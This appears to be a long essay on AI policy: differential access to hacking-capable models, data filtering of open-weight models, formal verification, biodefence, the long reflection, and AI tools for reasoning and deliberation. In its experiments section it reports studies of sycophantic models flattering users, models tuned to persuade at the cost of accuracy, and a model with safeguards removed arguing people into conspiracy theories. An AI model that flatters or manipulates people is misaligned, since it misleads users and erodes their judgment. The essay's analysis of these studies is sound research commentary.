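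Buterin's weakest premise is that wide access helps defenders at least as much as attackers. He sympathises with companies that publish their models' weights, because people in other countries would otherwise depend on a few American firms. The premise is reasonable for common software, since defenders can fix the flaws they find. It is much less convincing for pathogens, where one successful attack could kill more people than many defenders could save. Companies also cannot recall weights once thousands of people have downloaded them, whereas they can withdraw access to a model on their own servers within a day.

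Buterin suggests avoiding both dangers with a "transparent sandbox" in which institutions in different jurisdictions hold separate parts of a model's weights. In the simplest version, one country's computers would run the first half of the network's layers and send the result to another country for the second half, so neither could use the model alone. Splitting the model this way would slow every answer, and the safeguard would fail if a spy stole both halves or the two countries agreed to misuse the model.

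A recent discovery gives some support to those who want a few companies to stay ahead. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a joint statement by eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography. American security agencies published a similar warning. Mowshowitz says that some of AI's unexpected discoveries could be terrifying if closed American models did not have a large lead. The lead lets a discoverer warn people before attackers know the method. But outsiders must rely on the discoverer's word about how serious the danger is, and the warning helps only those who can replace their encryption before someone else makes the same discovery.

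### Differential access

With differential access, a developer gives defenders earlier or fuller use of a powerful system than potential attackers. This is a middle option between limiting the system to one holder and making it available to everyone. A 2025 cybersecurity framework distinguishes three approaches to differential access.

| Approach | Suitable capabilities | Who gets them | Main drawback |
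|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk ones, such as those open models already have | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders | Attackers can use them too |
| Manage access | Medium-risk ones | Defenders who pass identity checks, with controls on what each can do | It is complicated to run and slows adoption |
| Deny by default | The most dangerous, such as those that rival a state's hackers | A few closely monitored defenders, or only the developer and governments | Most defenders get no direct benefit |

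In all three, the developer tries to help defenders as well as hinder attackers. One criticism in the framework is that companies often consider only how criminals might use a capability. If a company then withholds it from everybody, criminals may get something similar from an open model or by theft, while honest organisations go without.

The developer begins by testing the model and choosing a goal, such as removing flaws from widely used open-source software. It then assesses possible defenders on maturity, meaning how securely they can use the tool, and criticality, meaning how much other people depend on them. The more dangerous the tool, the more mature a defender normally has to be. A large software supplier scores highly on both. An independent researcher may be less critical, but can still protect many people by reporting flaws in software they all use.

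Hospitals and water companies are often critical but not mature, so a strict rule would exclude some of the organisations that most need protection. Under the framework, a developer can help them indirectly by giving the tool to the companies that supply their software or manage their security, or by releasing a less powerful version. In one proposed scheme, a government or other trusted operator would keep sole control of a very capable system and use it to test other organisations' defences. An accelerator scheme would instead fund startups and established vendors to build security products for essential services.

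Under managed access, small businesses and the general public would usually get no direct use of a high-risk tool and would have to wait for their suppliers to release better products. This can work well when a supplier updates its software automatically, but it works badly when a small firm runs old equipment that nobody maintains, because finding flaws doesn't help a firm that can't afford to fix them.

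### Early access in 2026

Project Glasswing was a large trial of managed access. Anthropic chose firms whose software many other people use. It promised them free use of the model worth as much as $100 million, and said it would give another $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software. Mosk found that the firms disclosed many more flaws and kept up with the repairs, but the number of exploited flaws did not measurably change. The programme therefore probably shortened the time that those firms' products were vulnerable, but nobody has shown that their customers suffered fewer break-ins.

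A head start helps defenders more when patches reach users quickly. Suppose defenders find flaws at a steady pace throughout their lead, and the vendor needs four weeks to write each patch. The table shows the share of those flaws that a user has patched by the time attackers get an equally good tool.

| Time the user takes to install a patch | Lead of 12 weeks | Lead of 30 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 50% | 80% |
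| 3 months | 0% | 43% |
| 6 months | 0% | 0% |

A 30-week lead may not protect a user who takes six months to install updates, because finding and fixing the flaw also takes time. The user could even be worse off, because a published patch can show attackers where the flaw was.

The lead over open-weight models was probably about that large, though no single test measures it. Anthropic gave the firms access in April 2026. The AI-assisted attacks that Britain's NCSC reported from September exploited familiar weaknesses and did not need a model as good as Mythos Preview. On 4 November, about 30 weeks after Project Glasswing began, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 81% on a hacking test. Mythos Preview was scored on a different test, the UK institute's exercises, so the two scores do not show whether Moonshot had caught up.

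Google took a similar approach with Gemini 4 Carbon, releasing it first to vetted defenders. Artificial Analysis, which tests models, ranked it first on its overall index in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), when only selected users could run it. A week later, Moonshot published the weights of its own model. By then, attackers could download a capable hacking tool, so restricting Gemini 4 Carbon could deny them only the capabilities that Moonshot's model lacked.

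Early access also deliberately excludes some defenders. Anthropic excluded companies under Chinese or Russian control, which kept the model from some potential attackers. But it also left people who use those companies' products exposed to the same flaws as before, and many of them live in countries that are no threat to the United States. This supports Buterin's complaint that a few firms end up deciding who gets protection. Including those companies would also have been risky, since outsiders could not easily check that the companies used the model only for defence.

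### Security proofs for 123 libraries

A proof can protect software even when defenders have no head start over attackers. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). Anthropic describes the project in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026).

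The method is formal verification. Someone first writes an exact statement of what the program must never do, such as read memory that does not belong to it. Claude then writes a proof that the code satisfies the statement, and a separate program checks every step. If the proof fails because the code has a bug, the bug must be fixed first, which Claude did in some cases. Because the checker rejects faulty proofs, people don't need to trust Claude's reasoning, but they do need to check that the statement covers what they care about.

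Ordinary testing cannot give this assurance. A program that accepts 64 bytes of input has 2⁵¹² possible inputs, so a tester can try only a tiny fraction of them, whereas a proof covers them all. Proofs used to require too much expert work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. At that rate, 123 projects of the same size would take 2,460 person-years, though many libraries are much smaller than seL4 and the properties Claude proved may be much simpler.

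The guarantees are narrow. Claude proved that single-threaded test programs built from one library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof does not cover longer inputs, multithreaded programs, or other kinds of mistakes, such as accepting the wrong password. A flaw in the chip could also invalidate the guarantee.

Within those limits, the project may be the most durable of the 2026 efforts. A defender who searches for flaws may miss some that a better model will find next year. A correct proof that rules out a memory error still holds when attackers get a stronger model, so its protection does not depend on how far behind open-weight models are. Users benefit only once they install the proved version, and a later change to the code can invalidate the proof until someone redoes it. The figure of 123 counts libraries with proofs and does not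 measure how many break-ins the project prevented.

### Filtering what an open model learns

Moonshot tried to make an open-weight model less useful to attackers before publishing it. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), the company removed cyberattack material from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

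Filtering therefore removed 9.5 points of a 57.5-point improvement, or about one sixth. The model probably kept the rest because hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which a company cannot filter out of a model it wants to sell to programmers.

A small drop in the score can matter in a long attack. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. If an attack had ten independent steps and the model succeeded at each one as often as it did on the test, its chance of completing all ten would fall from 37% to 12%. But an attacker who could try five times would have a 48% chance of succeeding at least once. Filtering is therefore more useful against attackers who get only one try before a defender notices them.

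Releasing the weights publicly weakens the protection further, because anyone with suitable computers can train the model on the missing material. That takes some skill and money, so filtering may hold back casual criminals longer than professional ones. Filtering also makes the model less useful to defenders, such as companies that use it to test their own networks.

Moonshot's filtering did not keep a capable hacking model from the public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was far better at hacking than the model it replaced, and by 3 December it led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, as Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Filtering was better than publishing the unfiltered model, but it did not give defenders the extra time to install patches that a delayed release would have.

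### Biodefence

Defenders in biology cannot release a fix overnight, as they might with a software patch, so they need a longer head start. OpenAI has supported biodefence partly by funding other organisations to work on it. In 2025 it planned a summit for government researchers and charities, and led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, a startup that wants biological defences to grow along with AI's capabilities. The startup plans to use AI to identify possible threats and prepare treatments before anyone needs them.

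This investment is a sensible application of differential technological development, but its value as a defence depends on whether it leads to treatments that have passed safety trials, factories that can produce them, and a shorter time between the discovery of a new disease and the first protected patient. An AI model that suggests thousands of promising molecules does not shorten that time if none of them reaches a clinic.

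Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine took far longer to test than to design, and its last large trial did not begin until late July 2020. If a vaccine against a closely related virus had already gone through early trials, the company might have saved several of the six months before the large trial. AI could help choose which viruses to prepare for, but people would still have to run the trials and pay for them without knowing whether the disease would ever appear.

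The spread of open tools makes it urgent to prepare defences, because restricting access to some models does not protect people from a pathogen that someone designs with a public one. Some defences work even if attackers have better AI than defenders. One is clean indoor air, which Buterin has promoted since his first essay on d/acc. Even with a better model, an attacker cannot easily design a pathogen that gets past a filter. The main obstacle is installing the equipment in enough buildings, which takes money and labour more than intelligence.

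## The wisdom needed to use powerful technology

The effects of most powerful technologies depend heavily on the decisions people make. An air filter is an exception, because it protects people even when they decide badly. Many writers conclude from this dependence that humanity needs more wisdom before it gets more power. Nobody can fund or measure wisdom as a single quantity, but it has at least four parts, and people can have some without the others.

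| Part of wisdom | An example of its absence |
|---|---|
| Knowing what is worth wanting | Aristotle devoted much of his life to ethics and still defended slavery |
| Foreseeing consequences | Refrigerator makers adopted CFCs without knowing that they would damage the ozone layer |
| Being able to coordinate | Ten countries each build a technology that leaves all ten worse off |
| Being motivated to act well | Organisations tolerate security flaws that they know about and could fix |

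Knowing what is right does not guarantee the motivation to do it. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors of other subjects in five American states. Sixty percent of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19% of the non-philosophers. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, not far below the 45% of non-philosophers who had.

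### A genie that grants any wish

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom lists four conditions that would put humanity in a good position to choose its future:

- far greater intelligence and knowledge, and sounder judgment
- far greater ability to solve global coordination problems
- far greater technological capability and physical resources
- values that people have not corrupted on the way there, and have improved if possible

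Coordination and capability give people more options. Judgment helps them predict what each option would lead to and how it would affect the things they value. Uncorrupted values make them more likely to want the good options.

His condition about judgment combines two parts of wisdom, foreseeing consequences and knowing how good or bad they would be. Capability is not part of wisdom, but a wise civilisation could do little without it. The condition about values is the hardest to apply, because people whose values have changed usually approve of the change. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, notes that history's movement towards modern values is weak evidence of moral progress. People today judge history by those same values, so they would see the movement as progress either way.

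Bostrom imagines a genie that reliably grants one wish, which everyone has agreed on. The genie cannot disobey and people have no conflict to settle, so the remaining danger is that they choose the wrong end and wish for a flawed realization. Alignment research might produce a superintelligence that safely does exactly what its users ask, but the same danger would remain because someone would still have to know what to ask for.

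In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the philosopher William MacAskill, who works at Forethought, described a world in which people live alongside trillions of AI beings and said, "I have no clue what that good society looks like." *Convergence and Compromise* describes one way people could get it wrong. Developers could design digital minds that willingly serve people and truly enjoy it, and the arrangement might still be bad. Past reforms often came about because mistreated people protested, but these minds would never protest.

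The genie grants only one wish, and nobody can take it back. People usually make real decisions in smaller steps and can correct some of their mistakes. Even with the genie, a cautious group could wish for good advice and the power to change its mind. The example therefore supports caution about permanent choices much more than about ordinary ones.

Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion from uncertainty about morality. Suppose an action would reduce the number of species and have no other effect that matters. People who are unsure whether biodiversity is valuable in itself, but sure that losing it would do no good, have a reason not to take that action. In real choices, the action usually has some benefit to weigh against the possible loss. Bostrom's advice to keep options open rests on the same kind of uncertainty.

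### Advancing understanding ahead of power

People who lack the understanding to use a technology well could try to gain that understanding first. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon proposed this in a paper on superintelligence. They argued, in a passage quoted in a forum post by the research group Convergence Analysis, that a good outcome may depend on solving problems in decision theory (how to choose rationally) and value theory (what is good) before anyone builds a superintelligent system. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development does not obviously cover such problems, since their solutions are not technologies in the ordinary sense. Muehlhauser and Salamon therefore called for differential intellectual progress, defined as "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress".

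Convergence Analysis treats Bostrom's principle as one part of this idea, and both as parts of differential progress, a broader concept that also includes changes that need no new ideas. For example, democracy could spread to more countries, though Convergence Analysis does not assume that this would reduce risk.

In *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013), Brian Tomasik suggests that society should advance social science and philosophy relative to technology. He imagines people in the Middle Ages developing technology so fast that they were about to build general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved quickly too, but they would have missed the centuries of learning since then. Tomasik expects they would have made worse decisions about AI as a result.

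He admits that many policies could help or harm.

| Policy | How it might help | How it might harm |
|---|---|---|
| More education | People understand one another and the world better | More people become able to develop dangerous technology |
| Growth in rich countries | Trade, stability and time for reflection make war less likely | Technology advances before institutions adapt |
| Growth in poor countries | Democracy may spread, and more countries may join global institutions | More countries can afford an arms race |
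| Better forecasting methods | Governments see dangers sooner | Research speeds up, and armed forces can use the forecasts too |

Tomasik favours philosophy and interdisciplinary work over more schooling in general. Economic growth is harder to judge. He accepts that richer societies tend to be more reflective, but what matters is whether fast or slow growth makes them wiser for each increase in wealth.

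Suppose that superintelligence will arrive when the world economy has doubled in size. That takes 35 years at 2% growth and about 18 years at 4%. If institutions improve with wealth, they will be equally good at that point in either case. If they improve mainly with the passage of time, through elections, treaties and the education of new generations, faster growth gives them 17 fewer years to improve. Similarly, in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, faster growth makes people safer only if safety measures keep up. Tomasik leans towards slower growth but calls the overall effect unclear.

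He also warns against selective reflection, in which only careful people slow down to think and so lose influence over the result. He thought this mattered little for a slowdown in American technology as a whole, because most civilian technology spreads across borders anyway. It matters more for AI now that a few companies lead the field, as the dispute between Alexander and Buterin shows.

The proposal's main weakness is that nobody has shown how much general education in philosophy or social science improves decisions about technology. Schwitzgebel and Rust's survey suggests that people can study ethics for decades without behaving much better. Tomasik himself guessed that a dollar spent directly on the philosophical problems of AI would do more good than one spent on encouraging reflection in general.

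### The long reflection

MacAskill and Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, suggest a much more ambitious way to get the understanding first. Humanity would reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero, and then spend a long time working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible on a large scale, such as settling other stars. They call this period the long reflection. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord places it after humanity has made itself safe and before it tries to fulfil its potential.

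According to the EA Forum's *Long reflection*, Ord suggests that the long reflection should last "centuries (or more)", while MacAskill has mentioned a million years. In an interview quoted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. That would be 0.001% of a future lasting a billion years, equivalent to about seven hours of an 80-year life. By the calculation in *Astronomical Waste*, such a delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a good future by more than 0.001 percentage points.

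MacAskill wants so much time because people have often been confident about moral views that later generations found appalling. Aristotle was brilliant and took ethics very seriously, but he thought slavery was justified because it gave other people good lives. MacAskill expects that people today are making equally serious mistakes. During the reflection, he would still allow changes that nearly every moral view counts as good, such as ending poverty, learning more about the world and improving people's ability to empathise.

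**Security before reflection.** Critics of the long reflection doubt that people could make themselves safe without first making the choices they were supposed to reflect on. For example, Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* argues that removing the danger of nuclear war might require a world government or one dominant power. Creating either would be a major political decision that people might be unable to reverse. MacAskill thinks the participants might already have enhanced their own intelligence, but whether to alter human nature is one of the questions they would be there to discuss.

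Cremer and Kemp add a logical problem. Ord defines existential risk as a threat to humanity's potential, but leaves people to decide what that potential is during the long reflection. People would therefore have to remove all the threats to their potential before they knew what it was. Cremer and Kemp themselves give a reasonable reply, that almost everyone can already agree to avoid a few outcomes, such as extinction. This makes the proposal workable for extinction but not for dystopias, because people need moral views to recognise a dystopia.

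The researcher Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, points out that the promise of later reflection can make people complacent. If careful and compassionate thinkers come to control the future, they will probably avoid the worst outcomes. The greater danger is that events pass a point of no return before such people have any control. Keeping humanity alive so that its descendants can reflect helps most in the futures that were already likely to go well.

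A debate among ten billion people leaves open whether animals or digital minds would also have a say. Denying digital minds a vote would be unjust if they were conscious, but giving each one a vote would be risky because anyone with enough computers could copy a mind that agreed with them. The participants' own way of life could also bias them. Stocker suggests that if people had created and destroyed trillions of conscious AI systems to reach this stage, they might find reasons to excuse it, much as Aristotle defended the slavery on which his city depended.

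A group that expected a large advantage from settling the galaxy first would be tempted to leave before the reflection ended. For a 10,000-year reflection to have an even chance of lasting, the chance that somebody broke it would have to stay below about 0.007% a year. For a reflection of one century, the limit would be about 0.7% a year. Stocker argues that if everyone knew each group would benefit from breaking the wait, nobody could expect it to last, and everyone would have even more reason to leave. A strong enough penalty would prevent this, but he expects that only authoritarian institutions could impose one.

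Governments have sometimes postponed a decision without a world government. Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, and the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 put their claims on hold and banned military bases there. A later agreement bans mining. The treaty has lasted 67 years, but governments have given up little by holding back, because mining under the ice would be very expensive. A ban on settling space would be easier to keep for the same reason, until settling space became less expensive.

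Fast AI systems could make the wait much shorter by doing most of the thinking in days, leaving less time for anyone to break it. Stocker replies that people would still face the same dangers while building those systems. Forethought's *How long is the long reflection?* (2026), an essay by Stefan Torges, raises another difficulty in its subtitle: "AI can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming." A person can read a summary of a thousand years of argument within a week, but may need years of experience to find out whether they can live by its conclusion.

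**Whether people would agree.** MacAskill originally hoped that well-informed people with enough time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. *Convergence and Compromise* is much less hopeful. People today broadly agree that health and wealth are good, but largely because both help with almost any aim. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that satisfying preferences matters both want better hospitals. With mature technology, the first might want to create minds in constant bliss, which the second could regard as nearly worthless.

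The essay compares moral reflection to walking. If two people start together and each walk ten metres, they will be at most twenty metres apart. If they each walk 100 miles, they could be 200 miles apart. People have done little moral reflection so far, so their present agreement is weak evidence that they would still agree after much more reflection.

If moral realism is right, and some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, people are more likely to come to hold the same moral beliefs. But they might find the truth so strange that they did not want to act on it. If there are no such truths, people with different starting points have little reason to reach exactly the same view. Stocker has another reason to doubt that there is a single answer. He agrees with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin that some real goods exclude one another. Athens gave its citizens a broad share in politics,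 Sparta demanded military discipline, and no city could have had both in full.

People may not need to agree if they can trade. *Convergence and Compromise* describes a case in which most people want a pleasant, familiar kind of utopia, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. A division like this works badly when one group cares about what happens in the other's share, for example because it thinks the minds there are suffering. It also needs protection against groups that threaten to do harm unless others meet their demands.

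These problems make a reflection lasting thousands of years very unlikely. It is easier to defend a more modest version in which people identify a few irreversible decisions, postpone each one separately, and let the rest of life go on.

### AI tools for reasoning and coordination

Even a modest delay is more useful if people can think better during it. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) proposes deliberately speeding up AI applications that would help people reason and coordinate. Forecasting systems, fact-checkers and assistants for philosophy would improve reasoning. To help with coordination, an automated negotiator could search through far more possible agreements than diplomats have time to discuss, and could take each side's secrets into account without revealing them to the other. An AI arms inspector could report whether a country was complying with a treaty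 without disclosing anything else about its weapons.

According to the essay, people could probably bring the most profitable tools forward by only weeks or months, because companies will build those anyway, but could bring neglected ones forward by years. Developers could collect examples of serious mistakes in decision-making and train models to spot them, or create a test of how well a system negotiates. There are no results yet to show how well these planned tools would work.

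A few months could still be important. In *Project ideas*, Finnveden argues that nobody knows whether AI will be able to answer hard questions before it can cause the problems, so people may not be able to leave those questions to future AI systems, as is commonly suggested. For example, excellent AI advice on controlling a cheap new weapon would not help much if it came a year after the weapon.

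Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) expects this kind of delay to shrink as AI takes over more research, since anyone willing to pay for enough computing power will be able to build strong reasoning tools quickly. Getting people to trust the tools to the right degree may take longer. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* warns against too little trust and too much, and suggests an independent organisation to evaluate how truthful popular AI systems are.

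Some researchers want to make the AI itself wise. *Imagining and Building Wise Machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems lack metacognition, the ability to monitor and manage one's own thinking. A system with good metacognition would recognise the limits of its knowledge, consider other people's points of view, and notice when a familiar method did not suit a new situation. These skills would help an AI adviser foresee consequences, but they would not determine its values, so a humble and perceptive adviser could still serve a bad aim.

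A LessWrong post, *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence*, expresses the hope that AI advisers that reason well would recognise an uncontrolled burst of AI self-improvement as too dangerous and help persuade people to pause. This is possible, but people could ignore the advice. *Convergence and Compromise* observes that politicians tend to pick advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to achieve their own goals rather than whether those goals are mistaken. Companies and governments may choose their AI advisers the same way.

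MacAskill thinks it would be reckless to tell an AI to work out what is right and then do it. He would prefer that AI systems supply arguments, and perhaps new kinds of experience, while people make the judgments, at least for a very long time. Whether people would really be in charge under this arrangement depends on how easily an AI could persuade them.

### What the experiments found

*AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, Science, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on AI and group decisions. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote down their opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements that the whole group might support, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The members then criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it.

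In experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and found them clearer and less biased. Group members' views also tended to converge. The AI's advantage was small, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, so a professional might have done better. The system also did not check facts, so a group could unite around a mistake. The experiments tested coordination and do not show whether the groups' conclusions were wise.

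*Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether AI can correct false beliefs. In the study, 2,190 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and a model responded to that evidence. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later.

Advice on personal conflicts gave much worse results. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that eleven leading models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who dealt with a flattering AI became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers more highly and trusted the AI more. The market may therefore fail to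 supply good judgment, because a company that gives its customers what they like may make them less wise.

The same abilities are useful to manipulators. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Training a model to be persuasive increased its effect by as much as 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. If an ordinary conversation moved people's opinions by 8 points out of 100, a 51% increase would make that about 12. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

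In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) extended the conspiracy experiment by telling the model to argue either for or against a theory. The 2,724 participants were Americans who were unsure about the theory they discussed. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief as effectively as it lowered it, and the standard version did nearly as well. The model was far less able to promote conspiracy theories when told to use only accurate information.

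Alexander's idea that debate favours whoever is right therefore seems to hold for AI only if both sides have to be accurate. Otherwise, an honest adviser has little or no advantage over a dishonest one. A developer can require accuracy on its own service, but cannot impose it on someone who runs an open model privately. These experiments all measured opinions or intentions, and none tested whether AI helps people choose better long-term aims.

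*AI for epistemics*, a Forethought article from April 2026, suggests that AI could, at best, make finding out the truth easier than lying. It also warns that AI could make the world more confusing without anyone intending it, and that hostile groups could use it to disrupt other people's thinking. The article argues that either trend could reinforce itself. People who reason well can choose better tools, whereas Finnveden fears that people with poor judgment may no longer be able to recognise a better source.

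Coordination tools can be misused too. *AI Tools for Existential Security* warns that they could help a small clique take power and keep it. A tool that lets people make binding commitments could also let them make credible threats, or fix a choice permanently before anyone understands it well. Two laboratories might use the same software to agree to slow down or to agree to exclude all their competitors. Forethought's later podcast episode *AI for civilizational sanity* discusses whether such tools are more likely to lead to healthy cooperation or collusion. Requiring the parties to publish their agreements would make collusion harder, but would also rule out some useful confidential deals.

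### Who decides who is wise

The claim that humanity lacks the wisdom to use a technology raises the question of who has it. Since Plato imagined philosopher-kings, rulers have claimed that superior understanding entitles them to power, and a threat of extinction makes that claim more persuasive. Cremer and Kemp argue that a small and unrepresentative group should not have special influence over the fate of humanity. They ask who Ord means by "we" when he writes that people will have time to think once they reach safety.

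Cremer and Kemp point to nuclear weapons as a warning. The danger of sudden war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack, and to keep far more of its military planning secret. They call the general pattern the "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to danger by strengthening their own authority. They cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments had more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. The study gives no support to the idea that concentrated authority saves lives, but it does not prove that the powers caused the deaths, since countries with such powers may differ in other ways.

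Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to deliberate about which risks are worth taking and to approve any major policy. They argue that this would be wiser as well as fairer, relying partly on a result by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a diverse group of problem-solvers does better than a less diverse group whose members are individually better. The result supports including citizens in foreseeing consequences and finding solutions. It gives less support for including them in choosing goals, because it assumes that everyone in the group already agrees on what counts as a good solution.

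Ireland's recent history is better evidence about ends. In 2016, a citizens' assembly of 99 randomly chosen people and a judge began discussing the country's ban on abortion. In 2017, 64% of the members who voted on the question favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons. In a 2018 referendum, 66% of voters chose to remove the ban from the constitution. The assembly gave people time and information, but voters made the final decision. The process took about a year and a half, which is quick for such a divisive question but slow compared with progress in AI.

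One reply to the objection is that majorities also make moral mistakes, and have often done so about people who could not vote. Future generations, animals and perhaps digital minds have no vote now. This is a good reason to protect their interests to some extent, but a small ruling group may ignore those interests just as easily and is harder to remove.

Another reply is that reducing existential risk need not conflict with democracy. Bostrom considers it plausible that, after informed deliberation, most of the world's population would favour policies that reduce it, even if they gave no weight to future people. Cremer and Kemp partly agree, since they think citizens are often more cautious about catastrophic risks than their governments. But people who want to prevent extinction may still reject some measures, such as the surveillance that Bostrom describes.

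Separating the parts of wisdom answers more of the objection. A virologist knows more than most people about what a new pathogen could do, and it is reasonable to rely on that knowledge, but it does not give the virologist authority to decide how much freedom other people should give up for protection. Experts can estimate the consequences of each option while a wider public chooses which option to take, as in Ireland. The division is imperfect because experts' values affect which options they study and how they describe them.

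AI advice could weaken the main statistical argument for letting many people decide. Suppose 1,001 voters each have a 51% chance of being right about some factual question. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 74% of the time. If they all follow the same AI adviser, the majority will be right as often as the adviser is. That is an improvement if the adviser is right 90% of the time, but everyone then makes the same mistakes, and whoever controls the adviser can control the vote. An assembly could reduce these dangers by using systems from several developers and hearing from people who disagree with the AI advice. However, models that learned from similar text may still share many errors.
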